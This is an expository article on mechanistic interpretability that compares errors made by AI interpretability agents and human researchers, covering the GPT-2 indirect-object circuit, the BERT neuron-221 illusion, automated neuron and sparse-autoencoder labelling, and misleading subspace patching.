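# Errors of AI agents and of human researchers in interpretability: which are shared, which are amplified and which are new

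## What interpretability researchers do, and how their errors can be compared with an agent's

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a network's training but do not write the procedures it learns, which are encoded in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of recovering these procedures into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Language models now do some of this work, and the more autonomous systems, called agents, propose and test explanations with little human help. How to check agents' work depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes as people, because safeguards designed for human mistakes may miss those that only agents make.

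### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, so the final vector is the sum of the input and all the layers' additions. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns that sum into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

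Two kinds of component write to the stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a transformed version of the content at the positions with high weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called *neurons*, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result. A neuron's activation is a single number per token.

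*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Many neurons have this property, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation, so researchers often look for *features* instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, in the simplest case a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is also causally relevant to it. Causal relevance takes more work to establish than prediction, and an explanation can look finished without it. A *circuit* is a larger unit, a set of components that together carry out a given task in a model.

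### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads responsible. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small, possibly because of stricter scoring. The right name can score higher than the wrong one without being the model's first choice.

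A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 heads implement this procedure, and they sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position into the stream, which signals a repeated name |
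| Induction heads | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads have written |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name to which they attend |
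| Backup name mover heads | Mostly stay out of the copying, but take it over when researchers disable the name movers |

The account did well on some tests and badly on others. To test what they call faithfulness, Wang and colleagues disabled all attention heads outside the circuit, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the remaining performance. Random removals produced small gaps, but a search for the worst removals produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not cover. The researchers also list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time. The paper is not a case of error, because it reports these limitations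 alongside its claim. If it had omitted them, it would have overstated what the same experiments showed.

### The tools

The simplest method doesn't change the model. Researchers run a large body of text through it, collect the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature (its *top-activating examples*) and look for what the passages have in common. If a neuron's top passages all mention drinks, that is some reason to suspect that the neuron represents drinks. The evidence is limited because the method records what accompanies the activation, not how the activation affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues add that the method relies on the interpreter's prior beliefs, and people may project familiar concepts onto a model that works with unfamiliar ones.

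The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to show which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped computing there. It captures only the vector's direct effect on the output and misses any effect the vector has by changing what later layers do. An S-inhibition head is therefore easy to miss, because it affects the answer through the name mover heads.

*Ablation* is an intervention in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network performs. The result depends on what replaces that contribution. Setting the output to zero is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they instead substituted the average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information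 about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Even with this replacement, ablation can understate a component's importance. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the model runs on "the capital of France is", with one activation taken from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two answers. The method doesn't reveal what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which changes a head's influence only on chosen later components. They used it to trace the circuit backwards from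 the name movers, whose output reaches the logits directly, to the heads that steer the name movers' attention.

### Explainers and agents

Two kinds of system automate this work. An *LM explainer* is a language model that receives fixed evidence about a neuron or feature, often its top-activating examples, and writes a description in one pass. A person has already decided which experiments to run. An *agent* chooses the experiments itself, runs them with tools over several steps, and reports a conclusion.

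In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a one-pass system and an agent, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and had each explain components of circuits from earlier papers. The one-pass system answered from attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results for ten prompts. The agent worked in rounds, each time reading the latest results, writing down three to five hypotheses and requesting the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. To test whether one head of the indirect-object circuit depended on the act of giving, the agent wrote a sentence that ended in "Sarah talked to", as a person studying the head might well have done.

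The agent HyVE, described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), separates the steps more strictly. It first writes and runs code to observe a component, then states a hypothesis about the component's role. Next it plans an intervention, specifies which result would refute the hypothesis, runs the intervention and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is refuted, it becomes context for the next round. After going through every component, the agent reports the role of each and describes the whole task.

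Both an LM explainer and an agent can misread their evidence, but only the agent can pick an uninformative experiment, write broken code or misreport what it ran. A human researcher can make all of these errors too, so the agent's errors can be compared with the human's step by step.

### What the three verdicts require

An error is *shared* if there are documented cases of both humans and agents making the same mistake at the same step of the work. If a human and an agent both describe an attention head wrongly, but one mistook a logit-lens result for evidence of causation and the other had a bug in the token indexing, the error is not shared.

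An *amplified* error is a shared error that agents make at a higher rate or in greater numbers. Showing this takes more than examples; it requires counting both the errors and the explanations, reports or experiments in which they could have occurred. Suppose an agent mistakes correlation for cause in 20 of 1,000 explanations, and a researcher does so in 1 of 10. The agent has made twenty times as many of these errors, at a fifth of the rate. Many errors at a low rate can still do harm by filling a database with false descriptions, but that is a different finding from a higher rate, so anyone who calls an error amplified has to say which they mean.

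A *new* error has no documented human counterpart in the field. An error can be called new only after a search of corrections, reviews and failed replications has found no human precedent. Even then the label is provisional, because people may make a mistake for years before anyone documents it. An agent that recalls the published indirect-object circuit from its training data is not clearly making a new error, because researchers also read papers.

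### Two records, collected differently

The field knows about human researchers' errors mostly from papers that corrected earlier papers. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions, and they list interpretations that later turned out to be false. An error rate can't be calculated from this list, because it doesn't show how many interpretations were made in total. The list also omits errors that researchers fixed before publication, errors in papers that nobody rechecked, and errors whose corrections were never published.

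Evidence of agent errors comes from benchmarks with known answers and from logs that preserve every failed attempt. Khan and colleagues could therefore report that between 52% and 93% of HyVE's code runs finished without an error, depending on which of four language models it used. Human researchers' scripts also crash, but the published corrections contain no comparable figure for them. Comparing agents' crashes with humans' published corrections would make agents seem far more error-prone than people, which the evidence does not support. The benchmark can also make agents look better than they are. Its 84 circuits have 1.94 components on average and sit in small models built to contain them, so errors that arise only in large circuits of naturally trained models are unlikely to appear.

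When there is no known answer, evaluators often score an agent against a published human explanation, so every disagreement counts against the agent. Haklay and colleagues checked one disagreement, over an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. Across 150 text samples, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The human label looks doubtful, but a simple scoring rule would have counted the disagreement as the agent's error.

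*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) makes agents' and human researchers' errors somewhat easier to compare. It applied one checklist to twenty research outputs by agents and ten code repositories by human researchers, so error rates can be calculated for both groups, though from small samples. The material was still unequal, because the agents had left plans, intermediate logs and prompts, while the human repositories often had no plan and the evaluators had to reconstruct one from the paper. This makes departures from the plan easier to spot in the agents' work.

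Even a well-documented agent error may not be an error of reasoning. In one case that Bai and colleagues examined, human judges faulted an agent for switching to another model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. The code switched models only as a fallback, after the first one had failed to load. Not explaining the switch would still be a reporting error, but it is not evidence that the agent chose the model for convenience. Pipelines also add errors. HyVE runs up to three rounds of hypothesis and test per component, and if none succeeds, it carries its latest hypothesis forward as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans of the four models but had the lowest share of working code, at 52%, so many of its good plans never produced usable evidence.

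Tools also complicate the judgement that an error is shared. The agent of Haklay and colleagues used attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, as human researchers do. If it mistakes a logit-lens reading for a cause, it repeats a known human error, but the similarity may come only from using a tool that makes the error easy.

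## Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

Collecting top-activating examples is one such tool, and researchers were reading single neurons by hand before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe studies of recurrent networks from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In BERT, a transformer that encodes a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word, a neuron's strongest examples failed to show what it represents, though the earlier findings had made it reasonable to expect that they would. Researchers could not have discovered this failure from a single dataset.

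### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron with three apparent meanings. The researchers ran sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and novels through the same BERT model, and for each source they read the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The Quora questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The Wikipedia passages opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The sentences from novels showed characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who read only the Quora questions could have labelled the neuron "song titles" and seen no reason to doubt it.

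The researchers had come close to doing this themselves. Their pilot experiments used one dataset and suggested clear meanings for many neurons. They caught the error when they tried to confirm those meanings on another dataset and many of them disappeared. They called the effect an *interpretability illusion*, meaning evidence that seems to explain part of a model clearly but is produced by something else. They did not recheck the earlier studies that had read neurons in the same way, so nobody knows how many published labels have the same fault.

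The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora to measure how common the illusion is. The corpora were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and novels. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the final vector at that position as a summary of the sentence. A "neuron" in this study is one of that vector's 768 coordinates, not a unit inside an MLP layer.

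Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and judged whether the sentences shared a pattern. Any common property counted, such as topic or length. Some sets held the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top ten for a random direction, a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 coordinates. The rest held ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

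| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

The researchers also counted the different patterns each neuron showed across the corpora and found an average of 2.5. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so each of the 25 sets is one neuron read in one corpus. It is therefore unclear how many different neurons the average covers.

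The last row of the table answers the simplest objection to the annotators' readings, since it shows that they mostly did not find a theme in arbitrary sets of ten sentences. The top-activating sentences did have something in common, and two people reading them independently could usually see it.

The random directions matter most because they separate a pattern in the sentences from a fact about the neuron. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is good evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent that theme only if the theme would probably have been absent otherwise. A random direction lets the researcher check this, because nothing in training would have assigned a concept to a randomly chosen mixture. Annotators found patterns for random directions just as often as for neurons, and the patterns covered just as many sentences. Finding a theme is therefore almost no evidence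 that the neuron represents it. With 25 and 33 sets, the study can't exclude a moderate difference between the two rates, but a difference as large as the usual inference needs is unlikely.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors and the annotators. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English. The sentence vectors from the four datasets formed separate clusters when plotted, and a linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. A neuron's top ten sentences from Quora and its top ten from the novels therefore come from different regions of the space, even where their activation values are similar.

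This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are any. The researchers point to *local semantic coherence* as the reason, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a given direction are often close to each other, so they often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Similarly, on a map where towns cluster by language, the ten easternmost towns might all be Polish-speaking, though "east" does not mean "Polish". On a map of another continent, the ten easternmost would share some other language.

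The researchers tested this by comparing distances. If a pattern comes from a local cluster, the distances among the top ten sentences should resemble the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap between these two groups of distances averaged 0.026 for sets that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for sets they found meaningless. The difference is statistically significant for all four corpora together (p = 0.0004), but in two of them it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Both averages are also small. Local clustering is a plausible cause with some support, but other causes may contribute.

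A few unusual sentences also turn up repeatedly. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest account for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric accounts for 56 of them. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then the most distant 10%, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

The remaining cause is the annotators themselves, six people who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions, sometimes several in the same set.

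BERT's directions may still have meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. *Global* concepts become more common along a direction wherever one starts, *dataset-level* concepts do so only within the region that one corpus occupies, and *local* concepts form clusters and have no direction. They looked for the first two kinds by sorting sentences into five bins by activation and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from bin to bin. Within a single corpus, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. In all four corpora at once, it did so for only 1.9%, which is still far above chance for four corpora. The words that appear most often in these pairs are common ones such as "can", "is" and "was". A global concept like this is hard to see in a neuron's ten strongest sentences because they have more conspicuous things in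 common.

The later paper *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt this evidence. The researchers computed the input that would activate a neuron most strongly, without requiring it to be a real word. Across 924 BERT neurons, these artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron produced an average of 1.3, about 3% as much. They conclude that a neuron's most activating word can't be a faithful account of what it encodes. This is probably too strong, because the artificial inputs lie in a part of the input space that words never occupy, so BERT does not receive them in normal use. The researchers also tested only single words without context. Still, inputs outside a dataset may activate a neuron more strongly than any example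 in it.

### Language models as readers

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to interpret neurons from their strongest examples. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how they ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and selected the five with the highest activations for a given neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activation on each token and wrote a short description. A language model then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

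GPT-4 worked from the same kind of evidence as the BERT annotators, but it saw only five excerpts, all from one body of text, while the annotators saw ten. The annotators could also answer that there was no pattern, whereas GPT-4 was asked for a description, which implies that there is something to describe. However, GPT-4 saw which tokens activated the neuron, and the annotators saw only whole sentences.

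Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these descriptions in two ways. They first checked whether each neuron activates on all texts that mention the described concept and on no others, so that both misses and false alarms count against the description. Then they intervened on the neuron to check whether it mediates the model's handling of the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4's pipeline had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the described concepts. Most human labels have not been tested this strictly, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But even a better reader of the same five excerpts would have to guess the neuron's causal role, because top-activating examples don't show its effect on the output.

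### Random models and shuffled explanations

Most later work labels features instead of neurons. It finds them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder determines which features are active on a given token, and the decoder stores their directions. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand.

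Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the random-direction test on a larger scale with random models. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left models that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the real and the randomized models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by *fuzzing*. In fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

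For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models. A further control showed that the scoring was not simply broken. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a stable identity, the scores fell almost to chance.

The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate. Heap and colleagues found that those features tended to activate on one token or a few and, unlike the trained model's features, did not become more varied in later layers. A description such as "activates on the word *serendipitous*" can be true of a random network, since even random weights process the same word consistently. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned something. Heap and colleagues argue that the average score can't show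 that sparse autoencoders capture what trained models have learned, but they don't claim that the autoencoders miss it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders that were partly random, while leaving the model intact. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from up to 15 top-activating passages. A second copy then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A version whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.88.

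That comparison is less damning than it looks, because "near" allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained freely. In another version, the researchers fixed the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. This version is the closest match to the random directions in BERT, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder evidently helps make features describable. But 30% is still a lot of presentable labels for activation patterns that nobody trained, and in a database each would look as sound as any other label.

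A simple rule can also do well on the test behind the scores without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing data on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores features with their labels and scores. The site crops most of the activating examples to 17 tokens around the peak, so the strongest token is nearly always the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating examples). The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a different assumption about where they fell, the rule reaches only 0.880, and its lead over the models is no longer statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969 and does not depend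 on that assumption.

Chen found no sign that the language models exploited the shortcut, though only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. But if a rule can score 0.97 on the data without reading the description, a high score is poor evidence that the description is good. OpenAI's original data have a similar flaw because they list the strongest excerpts first. After seeing the data, Chen devised a rule that predicts activity only on the first five excerpts. Its predictions correlate with the real activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

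Chen then built passages without the position cue and gave the scorer either the right description or one that belonged to another feature. Over 49 features, the scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average with the right description and 0.013 with the wrong one. When an open model with 8 billion parameters did the scoring, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. This is a single-author preprint and its main scorer is one commercial model, but the result is hard to explain unless the descriptions contain real information about their own features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this with its finding that features that reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start get noticeably higher explanation scores than features that don't.

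These findings are compatible with those on random models. Shuffling descriptions tests whether a label is specific to its feature, while randomizing the model tests whether the feature reflects anything the model has learned. A label can be specific to a feature even if that feature reflects nothing the model has learned.

Neither control repeats the comparison that exposed neuron 221, in which the same unit is read in several corpora. A 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues comes closest. According to Chen, it found that choices such as the corpus and the sample of examples shift explanation scores more than the autoencoder's design does, and also change which features rank highest. LM explainers thus depend on the corpus, as the BERT annotators did, but a change in scores does not show how often their labels change meaning from one corpus to the next.

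### Agents that write their own test sentences

An agent can test a neuron on examples it creates, not only on the ones it is given. This approach began in computer vision with MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024), which generates and edits images to find out what a neuron responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the idea to text. Its agent, InterpAgent, starts from a label that a language model wrote in one pass from top-activating examples. It then writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and revises the label based on the failures. The original label and up to four revisions are ranked using seven metrics.

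In principle, this addresses the cause of the error. A researcher who suspected that neuron 221 meant "song titles" could have written sentences about songs in the style of a novel, and sentences about something else in the style of a Quora question. Top-activating examples can include such sentences only if the corpus does.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone don't show that testing improved the labels, because each original was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking chose among them at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. With Gemini, in one of the two layers tested, the original won for 20.5% of features and each of the four revisions for between 17.5%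 and 24.5%, close to the 20% expected from a random choice. The right benchmark may be lower than 80%, because the agent can stop early and because revisions of one label resemble each other. If the revisions were so similar that they always ranked together, above or below the original, the benchmark would be 50%. Comparing only the original and the final revision, scored on sentences that the agent had not written, would be more informative.

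Individual cases are more persuasive. The original label for one feature, "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", missed the most obvious property of the examples, which was that they were in French. The agent noticed this, and all four revisions describe informal French in discussions of technology. For another feature, the agent found good support for both "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research", so it kept both and reported that the feature had several meanings. Reporting several meanings would have been sensible for neuron 221 too.

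The French example also shows how the old error can recur. All the revisions kept the technology theme of the original label, and the reported scores don't show whether informal French about cooking would activate the feature just as well. If the agent writes only sentences about technology, its corpus is again too narrow. Comparing its positive and negative sentences then can't show whether the feature depends on something they share, such as the technology theme.

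The results for two of the revisions are harder to reconcile. Both labels describe colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in nearly the same words. The sentences meant to activate the feature did so much more than the controls for one label, by 2.24 standard deviations, but less than the controls for the other, by 0.72. Since the labels are so similar, the difference probably lies in the sentences that the agent wrote for each. The second label still got a perfect score on one of the seven metrics, in which a language model uses the label to sort examples. If an agent writes sentences to fit a label, another language model can easily sort them by that label, whatever the feature does. The label did rank lower when the metrics were combined, finishing fourth of five.

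A separate experiment shows that the choice of test material can hide a neuron. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched a small model trained on Python code for neurons that distinguish 16 categories of code, including single-quoted and double-quoted strings. Human researchers had earlier identified four neurons in this model that handle quotation marks, and the automated search recovered two of them. It missed one because it measured activations at a different point. The other responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so a search for neurons that separate the two categories passes over it. People had written the categories, so they contributed to this omission as much as the system did.

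Agents that write their own tests can avoid the form of the error that comes from reading one natural corpus. It is unclear whether they usually do, because nobody has run such an agent on the same feature with several independent sets of test sentences and counted how often its label changed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the labels depend on how well the language model can think of informative tests, and that it does this less well for abstract or context-dependent features. Their system can also intervene on a feature to see whether the output changes, but the ranking doesn't use that test by default.

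### From a wrong label to a wrong circuit

A wrong label on a single feature does limited harm, since anyone who cares about the feature can look at more examples. The harm grows when researchers use labels to interpret something larger, such as a circuit made of sparse-autoencoder features. The circuit may have more parts than anyone wants to inspect, so it is natural to follow a path through it by reading the labels in order. For example, the first feature might be labeled as detecting the language, the second as detecting the topic, and the third as selecting a word.

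Errors add up across the labels on a path. Suppose, for illustration, that each label is right with probability 0.8 and that errors are independent. The chance that all five labels on a path are right is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The most likely outcome, at 41%, is that exactly one label is wrong. This may be the hardest case to notice, because a reader will tend to interpret the wrong label so that it fits the four correct ones. For all five labels to be right 80% of the time, each would have to be right about 96% of the time.

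In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same explainer will usually have labelled all five features from the same corpus. At the other extreme, if the labels are either all right or all wrong together, the path is wholly correct 80% of the time. That is better on average, but the remaining 20% of cases are worse. If the corpus misleads the explainer about every feature in the same way, the wrong labels will agree with each other, and their agreement would wrongly reassure the reader.

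The scores in this field mostly measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but a circuit is a claim about what each feature does to the next. Huang and colleagues found that labels could have almost no value for explaining those effects. Five labels could all describe accurately when their features activate and still give a false account of how the model reaches its answer.

Automation clearly increases the number of wrong labels, but its effect on the error rate is less clear. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a one-pass label costs $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini and a label from their agent costs $0.0061, so a thousand labels cost between $0.20 and about $6. Pipelines of this kind have already labelled millions of features. At that volume, even a low error rate leaves many wrong labels for other researchers and agents to build on. Nobody has measured whether language models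 misread top-activating examples more often than people do, because no study has given both the same sets of examples with random directions mixed in.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. This multiplies the work for a whole dictionary of features, but a researcher who wants to rely on a particular path has to check only five features on a second dataset.

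## Patching a subspace that the model does not use

A second dataset can help correct a mistaken account of when a feature activates, but it can't show what the feature does to the output. To find that out, researchers intervene, usually by activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can mislead too. Patching a single direction inside one layer of GPT-2 small shifted the output as if that layer carried the information the researchers were looking for, even though the layer contributes almost nothing to the task in normal operation.

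Patching a direction is narrower than patching a component. The researcher projects the activations from both runs onto the direction, which gives one number per run, and replaces the first run's number with the second's. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. If **a** is the activation in the run under study, **s** the activation from the other run and **v** a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

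**a** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**a**) **v**.

The same procedure works for several directions at once, which together span a *subspace*. Researchers patch subspaces because one component often handles several features, and replacing its whole activation changes all of them.

### How two useless directions make a working one

A patch along **v** can change the output only if the two runs differ along **v** (otherwise the bracket in the formula is zero) and moving along **v** affects something later in the network. A direction that the model uses to represent a concept meets both conditions. But **v** can also meet both by being a mixture of two directions that each meet only one. A *disconnected* direction varies with the concept, but no later part of the network depends on it. A *dormant* direction would change the output if the activation moved along it, but the activation has the same value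 along it in both runs.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the output equals the second. The run under study gives (1, 0) and the other run gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 in both. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. If we patch along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2, the projections are 1/√2 for the run under study and −1/√2 for the other, so the bracketed difference is −√2. Multiplying **v** by −√2 gives (−1, −1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), so the patch changes the output from 0 to −1.

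| Patch along | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (disconnected) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second axis (dormant) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Patching either axis alone has no effect, and neither does replacing the whole activation. Patching along the diagonal has an effect because it converts a difference on the first axis into a movement on the second. It also leaves the network in a state, (0, −1), that neither input produces. The movement is proportional to cos α · sin α, where α is the angle between **v** and the disconnected direction, so it is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest patch will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of the two axes.

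### A layer outside the indirect-object circuit

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers in later layers a signal that mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Because this signal has only two values, a single direction could carry it. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role to it, so a direction for name order found there would probably be spurious.

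The search method was *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues trained it on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, objects and places. The test pairs differed only in the order of the names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John". A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

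They measured success by how often the model outputs the wrong name and by how much the logit difference falls, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of 0% means the patch did nothing, 100% means the two names have equal logits, and more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
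| Direction that DAS found in this MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased GPT-2's preference for the right name. But replacing only one direction in that 3,072-dimensional activation removed almost half of the preference. Several heads together send this signal, so a component responsible for half the preference would count as a major part of the circuit. A researcher who had only the second row of the table would have had good reason to add the MLP to the circuit.

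(In the peer-reviewed version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain the first measure the wrong way round in a caption, where a higher figure means a less successful patch. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but an evaluator who found it in an agent's report would record it as an error.)

The rows "without its disconnected part" come from a check that Makelov and colleagues propose. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation, called the matrix's *nullspace*, have no effect on anything later. Any direction in the MLP splits into a part inside the nullspace and a part at right angles to it, and the researcher patches along the second part alone. If the model uses the direction, most of the effect should remain. For the MLP direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

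The residual stream has no such nullspace, because together the later heads can respond to every dimension of it. The researchers therefore removed only the part of the direction that the three main name movers ignore, and most of the effect remained. They also found that, of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads write name order to the residual-stream direction, as the published circuit implies.

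The second half of the check tests which part of the direction varies between the two kinds of sentence. In the MLP direction, the nullspace part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the part that can affect the output. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture (0.71 each) expected from the geometry.

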